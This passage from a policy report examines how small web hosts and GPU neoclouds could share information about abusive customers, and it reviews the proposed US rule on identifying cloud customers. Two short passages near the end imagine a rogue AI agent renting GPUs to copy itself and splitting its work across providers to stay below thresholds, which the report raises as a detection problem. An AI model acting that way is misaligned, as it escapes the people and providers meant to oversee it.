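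This evidence suggests that most small hosts and neoclouds would worry more about their reputation than about helping rivals, though none of it comes from such companies. But a neocloud with one dominant client has more to lose to a rival than most of the firms studied.

### Hashed identifiers

The simplest protection is to replace each email address, card number or internet address with a hash before sharing it. A hash can't be reversed, but anyone can hash a guess and check for a match, so this protects only values that are hard to guess.

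Internet addresses are easy to recover from their hashes. There are about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, and a computer that tests a billion a second can try them all in less than five seconds. A 16-digit card number is hardly safer. At least the first six digits identify the issuer and the last is a check digit, so someone who knows the issuer has at most a billion numbers to try. A competitor with a list of 5,000 companies it wants as customers can hash their email addresses almost instantly and look for matches in the shared data.

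Members can mix a secret key into the hash calculation to stop outsiders from guessing. But the other members, who are the competitors the host is worried about, can still guess because they need the same key to make their own hashes comparable.

Hashing takes a small host little effort. The members mainly have to agree on a format, because one capital letter or stray space changes the whole hash.

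### Private set intersection

Two companies can also use private set intersection to find the entries that appear on both their lists without showing each other the rest. Suppose a small host has four accounts and a cloud company has two suspended customers. Both companies use the same method to turn each customer's email address into a number, and each chooses a secret power, 3 for the host and 5 for the cloud company.

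1. The host cubes each of its four numbers, divides by 47, keeps the remainder and sends the four results to the cloud company.
2. The cloud company raises each result to the fifth power, divides by 47 and returns the remainders in the same order.
3. It treats its own two numbers in the same way, raising them to the fifth power, and sends those remainders too.
4. The host cubes these two, takes the remainders after dividing by 47, and compares them with the four from step 2.

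| Customer | Starting number | After one company's power | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's first account | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Host's second account | 3 | 27 | 42 |
| Host's third account | 5 | 31 | 41 |
| Host's fourth account | 10 | 13 | 40 |
| Cloud company's first suspended customer | 4 | 37 | 34 |
| Cloud company's second suspended customer | 5 | 23 | 41 |

The order of the powers doesn't matter, so a customer on both lists ends up with the same number. Here that number is 41, and the host learns that the cloud company has suspended the person behind its third account. The cloud company has seen only 8, 27, 31 and 13. With numbers this small, the company could try every possible power, but real systems use numbers far too large for that.

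Each company still learns how long the other's list is. The host will probably want to know why the other company suspended the customer, and asking reveals who the customer is. Members can also cheat by entering guesses. For example, if the cloud company received the results instead of the host, it could add its sales targets to its list and learn which were the host's customers. The host should therefore agree only to exchanges in which it alone sees the matches.

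For 10,000 customers, the matching takes very little computing, and most of the expense is staff time. A developer who needed a week to set the system up would cost about $2,600 at $65 an hour. Matching directly with every other member is a bigger burden, because 40 members form 780 pairs. Members of most schemes would want a central service to run the exchanges.

### A neutral intermediary

A central body can collect reports, remove the sender's name and pass on the rest. ENISA describes organisations running sharing groups that also remove commercially sensitive details and act as intermediaries between members and the police. Some groups let contributors keep control over the information they supply.

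The intermediary still sees everything, so members have to trust its staff and its security. NGSS lost that trust in CERT. In another incident that Gal-Or and Ghose describe, a hacker intercepted documents from CERT and published details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems' software. A small host may also doubt that an intermediary is neutral if the host's largest competitors sit on the board.

Removing the sender's name from a report doesn't always hide who sent it, because a report about a rare chip in a particular city may fit only one member. Still, an intermediary suits a small firm because it does much of the technical work, and the firm has one agreement to check instead of dozens. The firm pays for this mainly through its dues.

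### Delayed or combined reports

A host can delay its reports by a month so that competitors can't tell how many machines it has free today. But most of the abusive internet addresses in the Google study were active on only one day, so a month-old report is almost useless.

A scheme can also publish only totals, such as the combined number of accounts its members suspended for using stolen cards. Totals hide individual customers, but members can't use them to identify abusive customers. In a small group, a total may still reveal a member's own figure. If two companies together suspended 50 accounts, the one that suspended 42 knows that the other suspended eight. Including more companies makes it harder to work out any one company's figure.

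Abuse totals are cheap to produce. An hour of work a month at $65 an hour costs $780 a year. A host can use the totals to see which kinds of abuse are growing, but not to spot an abusive customer at signup.

### Receiving without reporting

A host that only receives reports risks revealing the least to competitors. If it matches those reports to its own records in-house, the other members learn little except that it has joined. It still has to pay for the matching software and for someone to investigate the matches.

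Full members may resent a host that receives reports without sending any, and see it as free-riding. ENISA's interviewees were more sympathetic, and said that a small company may have less to contribute and would feel uncomfortable if others challenged it. Such a host can still help the other members if it recognises a customer whom another provider has suspended and turns that customer away, because the customer then has one fewer place to go.

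## What draws small providers in without a legal duty

Customers can easily compare two hosts' prices but can't see whether either host reads its abuse reports, so a host that spends money on checking customers earns nothing for it. Economists call this problem information asymmetry, because the seller knows the quality of the product and the buyer doesn't. Dunst, a DreamHost executive, writes in *Why DreamHost Joined the Secure Hosting Alliance as a Founding Member* that web hosting customers who can't verify quality choose on price, which rewards the cheapest company. DreamHost would like to compete on something other than price, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

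In the earlier example, belonging to a scheme left a small host $25,000 a year worse off. The host has 10,000 customers, so an extra $2.50 a year from each would cover the loss. Many people would probably pay that much for a more careful host if they could recognise one. A good reputation could also bring in new customers, but the host would need more than 800, at a profit of $30 each, to cover the loss.

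Public measurements of abuse could show which hosts are diligent, but buyers of hosting may not care. Most abuse harms outsiders, so a shop owner has little reason to pay extra for a host with fewer phishing sites. Abusive customers could also use a public ranking to find the most careless host. Measurement is more likely to change a host's behaviour if carelessness also endangers its customers, or if the results reach someone with power over the host, such as the police or the company that rents it servers.

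### Correcting abuse counts for size

A simple count of abuse makes the largest hosts look worst. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have developed fairer measures. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (Noroozian, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) began with a question from the Dutch police about which providers in the country were the worst. The researchers worked with the police, prosecutors, the consumer and market regulator and the Dutch hosting association.

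Their method assigns each case of abuse to a company, then divides the company's total cases by its estimated size. Suppose a host with 200,000 websites has 400 phishing sites in a year, and another with 5,000 websites has 25. The larger host has 16 times as many phishing sites, but the smaller one has a higher rate, at five per 1,000 websites compared with two.

Each step can go wrong. Noroozian and colleagues used eight sources of abuse data, and 93 per cent of the cases appeared in only one of them, so a rating based on one source could change completely if another were used. Size is hard to estimate too. The usual measure is the number of internet addresses a company's network announces, but this makes large companies look better than they should, because they don't use all their addresses for hosting. Counting websites is fairer to most hosts, but it underestimates the size of those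 that give away free sites under one shared domain name.

The researchers also separate how often abuse occurs from how long it lasts. Frequency depends partly on attackers and the host's size, while duration depends mainly on how the host responds. Duration is the better measure for an abuse-sharing scheme to publish, because a host that uses other members' warnings to act faster gets a better score, and a host that looks harder for abuse doesn't get a worse one just for finding more.

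Small hosts are difficult to rate by any method, because a single year's figures can easily rank a careless host above a careful one. For example, a careful host with 500 websites might expect one phishing site a year, and a careless host of the same size 2.5. If the cases occur independently, the careful host will still have two or more in about 26 per cent of years, and the careless one will have one or none in about 29 per cent.

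In *Inferring the Security Performance of Providers from Noisy and Heterogenous Abuse Datasets*, Noroozian, Ciere and colleagues (2017) used seven sets of phishing and malware data to estimate each host's security. They applied a technique that examiners use to estimate a student's ability from questions of varying difficulty, treating each dataset as a question and the host's security as the ability. Each estimate has a margin of error and is adjusted for the host's size and type of business. After this adjustment, the estimates explained between 75 and 99 per cent of the variation in the number of cases in independent data.

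Even with seven datasets, though, the researchers found incidents at only 34 per cent of hosting providers. Their simulation suggested that small and large providers were equally likely to appear in the data after adjusting for differences in exposure. A small host may therefore have no recorded abuse simply because it is small, so a clean record doesn't give it much to advertise. Combining several years of data would help, but a new company would have to wait for its rating.

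The method also misses much of the GPU market. It counts a company as a hosting provider only if it hosts at least 30 domains, and a neocloud whose customers train models may host none. Neoclouds would need a different measure, probably one using data that only the companies hold.

Resellers also make ratings based on networks less reliable. The 2017 study found that an average of seven organisations shared each network, so abuse at one company can worsen another's rating. That is unfair to the company running the network, but it gives the company a reason to watch the small hosts that rent from it.

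### How much a host can do

Rating hosts on abuse makes sense only if their own efforts affect it. In *Herding Vulnerable Cats*, Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues (2017) tested whether those efforts matter in shared hosting, where many customers' websites run on the same server. They examined 442,684 domains at 1,259 providers for 15 signs of care, such as up-to-date software and secure settings. They grouped these signs into four factors and compared the factors with the number of phishing and malware sites at each provider.

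Differences between hosting companies explained 27 per cent of the variation in the security of server software, and 20 per cent for web applications, the programs that customers use to build and manage their sites. They explained only 7 to 8 per cent for the other two factors, which depend more on the people who run the sites. Hosts therefore influence the security of some of the software their customers use.

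Size alone explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse between providers. The four factors together explained 19 per cent of what remained for phishing and 10 per cent for malware. The differences between the best and worst hosts were still large. According to the model, among providers of the same size and otherwise alike, the tenth with the best web application security would have less than a quarter as much phishing as the worst tenth. The gap was more than twofold for the factor that mostly reflected site owners' work. Web application security mattered much less for malware.

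This was not an experiment, so some of the difference may come from careful customers choosing careful hosts. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues also caution that their signs of care may partly reflect how popular or complex a site is. But in the study by Vasek and colleagues, hosts cleaned infected pages sooner when they received a list of them, which also suggests that a host's actions make a difference.

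These results support rating hosts on software maintenance, which protects honest customers from intruders. They are weaker evidence about customer screening, because a host can keep its software up to date and still rent a server to someone with a stolen card.

### SemiAnalysis's tests of neoclouds

Neoclouds have already faced pressure from an outside tester. SemiAnalysis, a company that sells research on the AI industry, rates GPU clouds under the name ClusterMAX. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes the security problems SemiAnalysis found when it tested 32 clusters at 25 providers between April and July 2026. Many of the problems were simple and already publicly known. Some let one customer see information about other customers, including banks, research institutions and a national intelligence agency.

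SemiAnalysis told each provider what it had found and how to fix it, and allowed 90 days before publication. If a provider didn't respond, responded slowly or became confrontational, SemiAnalysis told the provider's investors and its current and prospective customers. No provider missed the deadline. SemiAnalysis either checked each fix itself or received written confirmation of it, which is weaker evidence. One provider made its fix within a week, while another needed repeated reminders over a few months.

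Telling customers is an effective way for a tester to put pressure on a neocloud that depends on a few of them, but a web host with thousands of small customers has no single customer important enough to call.

Providers also care about what a tester publishes. In April 2026, one provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or rephrase a sentence about how much of its network the testers had been able to see. The team said the wording could harm the brand and that engineers had fixed the problem by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding but corrected the month of the test. The complaint was reasonable if readers would assume the fault was still there. A rating that gives the date of each fix would be fairer to companies and reward them for acting quickly.

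An outside test also avoids a weakness of voluntary disclosure, which the Atlantic Council (2026) says distorts the public data because cloud companies decide which flaws to disclose. It also warns that customers may give security a lower priority when AI chips are scarce and they want access quickly. If so, a bad rating hurts a provider less during a shortage.

The tests measured security, not how providers handle abuse, so a provider could pass them all and still rent to abusive customers. SemiAnalysis also benefits commercially from publicity about neoclouds' failings, and SemiAnalysis itself is the source of the claim that its pressure ended well in every case. Its sample consists of providers that gave it a cluster, and the full set of tests needs at least four servers. Companies that rent out single GPUs received only light testing, although they can run SemiAnalysis's free security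 check themselves.

A tester could measure abuse handling in a similar way. With providers' consent, it could add made-up customers to the warnings a scheme shares, try to open accounts in their names, and publish how many providers noticed. Such a test would reward companies for using shared information. It would also work for a host that had never had a serious incident, unlike a count of abuse.

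### Nvidia's early notices

Nanos and colleagues recommend that neoclouds join a programme through which Nvidia tells members about security flaws before announcing them publicly. Members can then have a fix ready on the day of the announcement, when attackers also learn of the flaw.

Nearly all the benefit of advance notice goes to the member and its customers. Suppose four serious flaws affect a neocloud each year, it needs ten days to test and install each fix, and each day of exposure carries a one in 2,000 chance of a $500,000 break-in. It is then exposed for 40 days a year, with an expected loss of $10,000. Ten days' notice of each flaw would remove that loss, as long as the flaw stayed secret until it was announced. This makes notice worthwhile even to a company that doesn't care about anyone else's safety, and the company can't get the same notice by staying outside the scheme and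 relying on its members.

The advantage may be shrinking. Nanos and colleagues also suggest that AI is making such programmes irrelevant, because if a widely available model can find a flaw, other people have probably found it too. They quote Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who considers it a waste of time to keep bugs found by AI on a private list. But a neocloud without the staff to search for flaws with the latest models would still benefit from being told where to look.

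Nvidia's notices concern software and hardware, so they don't help a neocloud recognise a customer that another company has suspended. If a scheme offered both kinds of warning, the early notices would give companies a reason to join, and the scheme could ask for abuse reports in return.

### The Secure Hosting Alliance

The i2Coalition, a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, has tried to use a seal to identify careful hosts. In its 2024 call for members, *Secure Hosting Alliance (SHA)*, the coalition urged hosts to stop competing on price and agree on standards that would set them apart from "fly-by-night pretenders". i2Coalition (2025) announced in February that the alliance was starting with 23 hosts and affiliated companies. HostScore's *New Web Hosting and Cloud Industry Alliance Forms* lists among the founders large firms such as GoDaddy, Cloudflare and Hostinger,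 and less prominent hosts such as BigScoots and Blacknight Solutions.

Joining the Secure Hosting Alliance is fairly easy. According to i2Coalition's undated *Secure Hosting Alliance (SHA)- Registration Page*, the only requirement is i2Coalition membership, though the alliance may later admit only companies that meet its standards. Hosts can vote and call meetings of their own, while other companies take part without a vote. i2Coalition's *Small Business Membership*, also undated, lists dues of $400 a year for companies with revenue below $500,000 and $800 for those below $1 million. Current rates may differ, since i2Coalition tells companies in its membership terms to ask for them.

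The seal requires more work. In CircleID's *Building a Trusted Internet Starts with Hosting Providers*, the alliance's director, David Snead, writes that a certified host must publish its rules for customers, name a contact for abuse reports, deal with confirmed threats first, and have plans for outages and lawful procedures for government requests. The host must also file a statement each year that it still complies. None of this requires a host to share information about its suspended customers with other members.

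In return, members can help write the standards, attend meetings and, once certified, display the seal. Dunst also says the alliance creates channels for sharing information about threats and coordinating the removal of harmful sites. The i2Coalition's announcement lists cooperation against fraud and abuse as a goal. For now, the alliance seems closer to a quality mark than to a scheme for sharing abuse information, but members who meet regularly may find it easier to start such a scheme.

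By August 2026, the alliance's public list had 19 certified hosts and brands, according to Dunst. Some of the brands share an owner. Automattic's *Pressable, WordPress VIP, and WP Cloud Partners Earn Secure Hosting Alliance Certification* (2026) reports that two of the company's brands had earned the seal. The i2Coalition's announcement doesn't break down the founders by size, so it is unclear how many small hosts belong to the alliance.

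Automattic acknowledges that the largest and best-resourced hosts have found the seal easiest to obtain. It now pays for its partners' certification through its WP Cloud business. Three specialised providers, Convesio, Ivapix and Infinite Source, have earned the seal this way. Partners don't pay the fee, but each still has to write and follow its own policies.

A seal can attract buyers if careful companies can get it much more easily than careless ones. DreamHost fits this pattern, because Dunst writes that it already worked as the alliance recommended. A careful host with five employees may have the right habits but no documents to prove them, and writing those documents would take it nearly as long as it would take a large host. Dunst gives no figures showing that the seal has won DreamHost any customers.

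### The Internet Infrastructure Forum

The Internet Infrastructure Forum brings together more kinds of company: hosts and cloud companies, internet service providers, companies that manage domain names, and networks that deliver web content. De La Chapelle (2026), in *Addressing Deceptive Exploitation of People Online*, explains why they need one another. If a domain company suspends a fraudulent shop's name but the host leaves the site running, the criminals can register another name and point it at the same site. De La Chapelle heads the organisation that acts as the forum's secretariat.

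About 50 organisations attended the first meeting, in Amsterdam in February 2025. The forum met again in Paris that September and in London in February 2026, and planned a fourth meeting in Toronto for September 2026. Participants accept principles that include a commitment to coordinate and share data. Their working groups deal with practical matters, such as what evidence an abuse report should contain and how to automate the response.

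In June 2026, de La Chapelle said the forum was still working out how to share data. One possibility is that a site's host would receive an automatic alert when a domain company suspends the site's name. A small host would benefit from such alerts, and from better evidence in abuse reports, even if it never attended a meeting.

*Groundwork for the Internet Infrastructure Forum (IIF)* (2025), eco's report on a preparatory workshop, lists 20 organisations, including Google, Cloudflare, Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and a few smaller companies. Participants named the cost of technology and monitoring as an obstacle for small providers. Oliver Werner, who runs the host netcup, and Tobias Knecht of Abusix, a security company that sells tools for automating abuse handling, argued that such work needn't be expensive if a company automates it well. Neither the report nor de La Chapelle gives a fee or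 a count of small hosts.

### A proposed centre for AI threats

In March 2026, the Atlantic Council proposed that the US government set up an information sharing and analysis centre for AI. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the centre, working with the government's AI standards centre and the White House's cyber office. The centre would collect information about threats to AI systems, flaws in models and attackers' methods, and help companies and agencies respond in real time.

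A neocloud could use such warnings to protect the models its customers train. The Atlantic Council notes that newer AI clouds may have less mature security than hyperscalers. But the proposal doesn't cover customers who misuse rented machines, and it includes no fees or special terms for small firms. To be useful to ordinary hosts too, the centre would need to collect indicators about accounts and payments as well as attacks on AI.

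### Matching a scheme to the barrier

The table applies several designs to the small host from the earlier example, whose membership costs $40,000 a year and brings it $15,000. All the figures except the $800 fee are invented.

| Design | Barrier it lowers | Yearly cost to the host | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary membership | None | $40,000 | −$25,000 |
| Contributors only | Free-riding by other members | $40,000 | −$25,000 |
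| Fee of $800 instead of $3,000 | Dues | $37,800 | −$22,800 |
| Shared investigators | Staff time | $34,000 | −$19,000 |
| Free access without reporting | Dues, legal work, preparing reports | $17,000 | −$2,000 |
| Subsidy of $25,000 | The whole shortfall | $15,000 | $0 |
| Membership through an upstream provider | Legal work, software, most routine work | $13,000 | $2,000 |

**Fees scaled to company size** are easy to introduce but save this host only $2,200. They may matter more as a sign that small companies are welcome, especially if members also have a say in how the scheme is run. The Irish Internet Hotline (2025), for example, lets members stand for election to its board, subject to approval. This could reassure a small host that fears a scheme run by its largest competitors.

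**Free access without reporting** saves much more. The host pays no dues, accepts short terms of use and doesn't prepare indicators. In the example, it still spends $9,000 on legal advice, software and routine work, plus $8,000 on investigations and mistakes. It nearly breaks even, so a slightly more useful feed could persuade it to take part.

**A rule that only contributors receive data** addresses free-riding rather than cost. As the example of the 40 hosts showed, it can hold a group of similar companies together but exclude the smallest. The sign-up form for SDF, a scheme against domain name abuse, offers a mild version in which members share data and can use a reputation service. A scheme could also accept a smaller contribution, such as telling other members whether each warning was accurate. This would take a host only a few minutes per match and would help the others avoid false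 warnings.

Sharing investigators saves hosts less than one might expect, because it doesn't reduce the work of investigating each host's matches. Suppose 20 hosts together employ two analysts for $260,000 a year, or $13,000 per host. Investigating matches takes almost half of the analysts' 4,000 hours, and that work grows with the number of customers. The saving comes from the remaining hours, because the analysts read each warning once instead of all 20 hosts reading it separately. Each host saves $6,000 a year compared with doing the work itself.

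The analysts could also work when a small host has nobody on duty. Participants at eco's workshop heard that criminals typically use a malicious domain for about six hours, while many contracts give a host 24 to 48 hours to respond. Two people can't cover every night, so more hosts would have to share the cost. The hosts would also have to trust the analysts with customer records. Companies that process abuse notices for many providers, such as NetBeacon and CleanDNS, already do part of this work.

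**A public subsidy** can close any gap if it is large enough. In the original example, the host's reports were worth $60,000 a year to others, so paying $25,000 a year for them would be good value, and covering 1,000 such hosts would cost $25 million a year. But Automated Indicator Sharing lost most of its participants even though it was free, so a government that pays companies just to join may get members who do nothing. Paying for matches that another member confirms would give hosts a reason to send useful reports, though the scheme would need rules to stop two companies from inventing matches for each other.

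**Membership through an upstream provider**, the company from which a small host rents its servers or network, lowers the most barriers at once. In the example, the provider spends $100,000 a year on lawyers, software and analysts, and recovers this by charging each of 50 small hosts $2,000. Each host pays another $11,000 for its own routine work, investigations and mistakes, and ends the year $2,000 better off. Automattic similarly pays for its partners' certification, although the partners get a seal rather than a feed of warnings.

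The upstream provider benefits from matching a small host's customers early, because their abuse can damage the whole network's reputation and leave the provider with complaints to handle. The small host may be less enthusiastic, because the provider could see all its sign-ups and might sell to the same customers. Private set intersection would hide most of this information from the provider if only the host received the matches. The contract could also forbid the provider's sales staff from using any of it.

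A GPU marketplace could play the same role for the people who rent out their machines through it. It already holds the payment records, so it could check each customer once on behalf of thousands of owners, who would not need their own lawyers or software. Owners could report misuse they notice on their machines, and the marketplace could match it to an account. The marketplace would still lose some commission, but it would be more likely to accept that if owners preferred to list their machines on marketplaces that check customers.

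## The proposed US rule on identifying cloud customers

Seals, early warnings and cheaper membership all leave providers free to decide whether to join. In January 2024, the US government proposed a legal duty that would have made every American cloud company check the identity of its foreign customers. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) gives as one of the reasons that foreign attackers rent American servers, do their damage and quickly move to replacements, which makes it hard for investigators to identify them. The proposal would have required providers only to know their own customers, so they could still have chosen whether to warn one another.

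### Who had to comply

The proposal covered every American company that sold infrastructure as a service, including resellers. It included free trials, virtual servers and whole physical machines, so it would have reached most small hosts and nearly every American company that rents out GPUs. The department also counted proxy services and content delivery networks, but not domain name registration. Basic web hosting might have fallen outside the rule if customers could run only software that the host had chosen.

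The definition set no minimum size. Read literally, it could include someone who rents out a single graphics card through a GPU marketplace, although the duty would fit the marketplace better because it holds the account. Foreign subsidiaries of American companies were exempt. Foreign hosts with no presence in the United States also had no duties unless they resold American servers.

The department considered exempting small companies but decided against it, arguing that attackers could use even a small unregulated provider to harm the entire network. This is Varian's weakest-member case, for which he also recommends a minimum standard.

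Small companies got two concessions. Each provider could fit its checks to its size and risks, as long as it met the minimum requirements for all providers. An American company that only resold another company's servers could also adopt that company's procedures by agreement. This would have spared many small hosts the work of writing their own, much as joining a sharing scheme through an upstream provider would spare them legal work.

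### Checking a customer

Each provider had to write KYC procedures, which the proposal called a customer identification programme. The provider first had to find out whether a new customer was a "US person", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone located in the country. If the customer was a company, the provider also had to identify its beneficial owners, the people who controlled it or owned at least 25 per cent of it. If the customer and any beneficial owners were all US persons, the rule required nothing more for that account.

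From a foreign customer, the provider had to collect at least:

- a name and address, and the places where the customer would use the service
- payment details, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer managed the account, with the time of each visit

The provider then had to verify the customer's identity before opening the account. It could use documents, other sources or both, as long as it could reasonably believe it knew who the customer was. The department left out national identity numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome. Providers also had to plan what to do when a check failed, such as refusing or restricting the account. They had to keep their records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

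Many providers already collect most of these details. Commenters on an earlier version told the department that companies normally ask for an email address and a payment method. The larger change was that providers would have to verify the details, since a working card shows that somebody can pay but doesn't confirm who they are.

The proposed rule would have required each provider to certify its programme to the department every year and report how many employees and customers it had, what tools it used to detect misuse, and how many foreign accounts it had not verified. A new company would have had to file this certification before opening its first foreign account, so a start-up renting out GPUs online would have needed a written programme before its first foreign sale.

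### Resellers, training runs and penalties

Under the proposal, a provider could do business with a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran similar checks. The provider had to certify each reseller's programme every year and give the department a copy within ten days of a request. If it learned that a reseller wasn't running the checks or wasn't trying in good faith to prevent attacks, it had to take steps to close the reseller's account, and to end the relationship within 30 days if the reseller did not fix the problem. This would have given large cloud providers a reason to watch small foreign hosts that they would otherwise see only as single customers.

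The proposal also required providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, even if the customer had done nothing wrong. Providers had to report within 15 days of learning of such a training run or becoming aware that one was highly probable. The report had to identify the customer and give the amount of computing, the dates, the type of chip and the measures protecting the finished model.

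The department planned to define a "large" model later. Executive Order 14110, which called for these reports, used a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. Suppose each chip at a neocloud with 1,000 GPUs performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. Even if one customer rented all of them, training a model of that size would take:

10²⁶ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or almost eight years

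A small neocloud would therefore hardly ever have filed a report. A rogue AI agent that rented GPUs to run copies of itself would not have triggered one, because the reporting requirement applied only to training models.

The department could fine a company up to $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. Wilful violations were crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

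The proposed rule would also have let the Secretary of Commerce order all American providers to refuse or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person or country linked to attacks. Providers could have suggested targets, so one company's evidence could have led all the others to turn a customer away. But providers would have had at least 180 days to comply with an order, and many indicators go out of date within a day. The orders might have worked against an established criminal business, but they would have been no use against someone opening accounts with stolen cards.

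### The department's cost estimates

The Department of Commerce (2024) estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The lower figure is a core group of cloud providers. The upper figure adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though the department acknowledged that most of them probably don't resell cloud services. Neither figure is a count of small hosts, and the department said it was difficult to tell how many small companies were in the market.

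The table adds up the department's estimates for a single company. It spreads one-off costs over ten years at a 7 per cent discount rate.

| Task | Low, per year | High, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule ($1,806 once) | $240 | $240 |
| Writing the programme ($9,440 once) | $1,256 | $1,256 |
| Checking new accounts | $3,894 | $38,940 |
| Updating the programme | $4,872 | $39,624 |
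| Yearly certification | $1,729 | $3,617 |
| **Total without foreign resellers or training reports** | **$11,991** | **$83,677** |
| Helping foreign resellers comply ($15,730 once) | $2,093 | $2,093 |
| Handling reports from resellers and on AI training | $4,084 | $11,000 |
| **Total with both** | **$18,168** | **$96,770** |

The department estimates that the rule would cost all companies together between about $270,000 and $172 million a year. Much of the range for a single company comes from two assumptions. The low estimate is based on 100 new accounts to check and one update a year, and the high estimate on 1,000 accounts and three updates. Each check takes about 20 minutes of a manager's time and costs $39.

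The estimates seem to leave out the work of sorting American customers from foreign ones. *Department of Commerce "Know Your AI Customer Rule" Must Protect Privacy*, by the digital rights group CDT, points out that providers would have to ask Americans for documents or other proof of their status too. If the small host opens 10,000 accounts a year, 9,000 of them for Americans, and spends two minutes on each American, this work would cost $35,400 at the department's wage of $118 an hour. With 1,000 foreign customers to verify and one simple update, the host's total is about $82,000, twice what it would pay to join an abuse-sharing scheme.

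Software could now do much of this work. If it cut the cost of sorting and verifying customers by three-quarters, the host's total would fall to about $27,000. But criminals can use AI to produce convincing documents, so the cheapest checks may not be good enough.

A small host might ignore the rule if it thinks a fine is unlikely. Suppose it cares only about money and expects at most one maximum fine a year. If compliance cost $27,000, it would comply only if it saw at least an 11 per cent chance of that fine. If compliance cost $82,000, the chance would have to be about one in three. A duty that covers every small host therefore needs either cheap compliance or a regulator with enough staff to find the companies that don't comply.

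### An exemption that rewarded sharing

A provider could avoid the identification programme by running an approved programme to deter abuse. The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, required such a provider to list the warning signs of misuse, watch for them and respond, for example by contacting the customer or closing the account. A board or senior manager had to approve the programme, and the provider had to train its staff and keep the list up to date. Exempt providers still had to file the reports on AI training.

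The Secretary would have judged each application on five factors:

- whether the programme suited the company's size and services
- how well it could deter, detect and respond to misuse
- how well the company supervised resellers
- how far it cooperated with law enforcement
- whether it took part in a consortium for sharing and analysing data in ways that protect privacy

Joining a consortium therefore counted in a provider's favour, but the proposal did not require it or guarantee members an exemption. It also assigned no weights to the five factors. An applicant had to explain how its own programme would use what it learned from the consortium, which would have discouraged companies from joining and then ignoring the warnings. The proposal did not require members to send warnings of their own.

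The consortium was also supposed to give smaller providers tools and expertise, which would have lowered some of the costs that keep them out of existing schemes. But the proposed rule didn't name a consortium, set a fee or provide funding for this help.

The rule would have given the small host only a weak incentive to join a scheme. Suppose identity checks cost the host $82,000 a year and the deterrence programme needed for an exemption costs $32,000. The exemption then saves it $50,000. Joining a scheme leaves it $25,000 worse off, so membership pays only if it raises the chance of exemption by at least 50 percentage points. Membership is unlikely to do that, since it is only one of five factors. The required increase would be smaller if the host could use the same staff and software for the deterrence programme and the scheme. If software cut the cost of identity checks to $27,000, however,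 the host would have no financial reason to seek the exemption.

A neocloud might have valued the exemption more, because it could lose sales by asking new customers for documents. In the earlier example, losing 2 per cent of sales cost a company with 1,000 GPUs about $330,000 in profit when the chips then stood idle. For such a company, a $40,000 membership with no other benefit would pay for itself if it raised the chance of exemption by a little over 12 percentage points.

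Getting an exemption would have taken time, because the Secretary would have had to consult the defence and homeland security secretaries, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence. The Secretary could also have withdrawn the exemption at any time. A company with its own lawyers could have handled the process and the risk of withdrawal more easily than one with five employees.

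### Legal basis and status

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended. It required the Department of Commerce to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers, along with exemptions and the power to restrict particular people and countries. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, added the checks by foreign resellers and the reports on AI training. Both orders relied on emergency powers over foreign threats, which helps explain why the rule placed few requirements on American customers.

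The department asked for early comments in September 2021 and received 21. It published the full proposal on January 29, 2024 and took comments until April 29. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Order 14110, which contained the instructions behind the training reports and most of the reseller duties. That revocation did not cover Order 13984, so the core identity checks and the exemption for providers kept their legal basis. The proposed regulation lists Order 13984 among its legal authorities but not Order 14110.

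In March 2025, AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed. Any later withdrawal or final version would appear in the government's docket, number DOC-2021-0007. In November 2026, the department separately introduced customer checks through the export rules for AI chips, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

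### The case for checks at compute providers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) takes the idea of checking customers' identities from banking. Training the most capable AI models takes so much computing that few companies can supply it, so checking those companies' customers is a convenient way to find out who is building such models. Renting out computing also gives a government finer control than selling chips does, because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

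Egan and Heim would require identity checks only for customers using more than a certain amount of computing power, and would adjust that threshold as technology changed. The 2024 proposal set a threshold for its training reports but not for its identity checks, which would have applied even to a foreign student renting one small server. Under Egan and Heim's version, an ordinary web host would not have had to check anyone. But a small server is enough to relay an attack or store stolen files, so a high threshold would also miss most of the abuse that hosts see.

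*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a broader role for providers. Besides securing their machines, providers would keep records, verify what customers were doing and act against those who broke the rules. Heim and colleagues argue that a provider can often tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing the customer has used, without looking at the customer's data. The information comes largely from records that providers already have.

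This kind of monitoring could help detect a rogue AI agent, which might have valid identity papers but use far more computing than its supposed owner ever did. It would work less well if the agent split its work among several providers and stayed below the threshold at each. The providers would then have to compare records to see the total, so even a scheme for large customers would need some way to share information.

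*Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gave the department similar advice. It supported a computing threshold for "large" models. Like the other paper, it also called for international cooperation, and it recommended working with allies on common rules because American checks alone would not stop attackers from using providers in other countries.

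### Cost and lost foreign customers

Industry groups were much less favourable. i2Coalition (2024), the trade association behind the Secure Hosting Alliance, expressed "grave concerns" about harm to a wide range of companies and to users' privacy. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposals would be ineffective, create new privacy risks and make American cloud companies less competitive.

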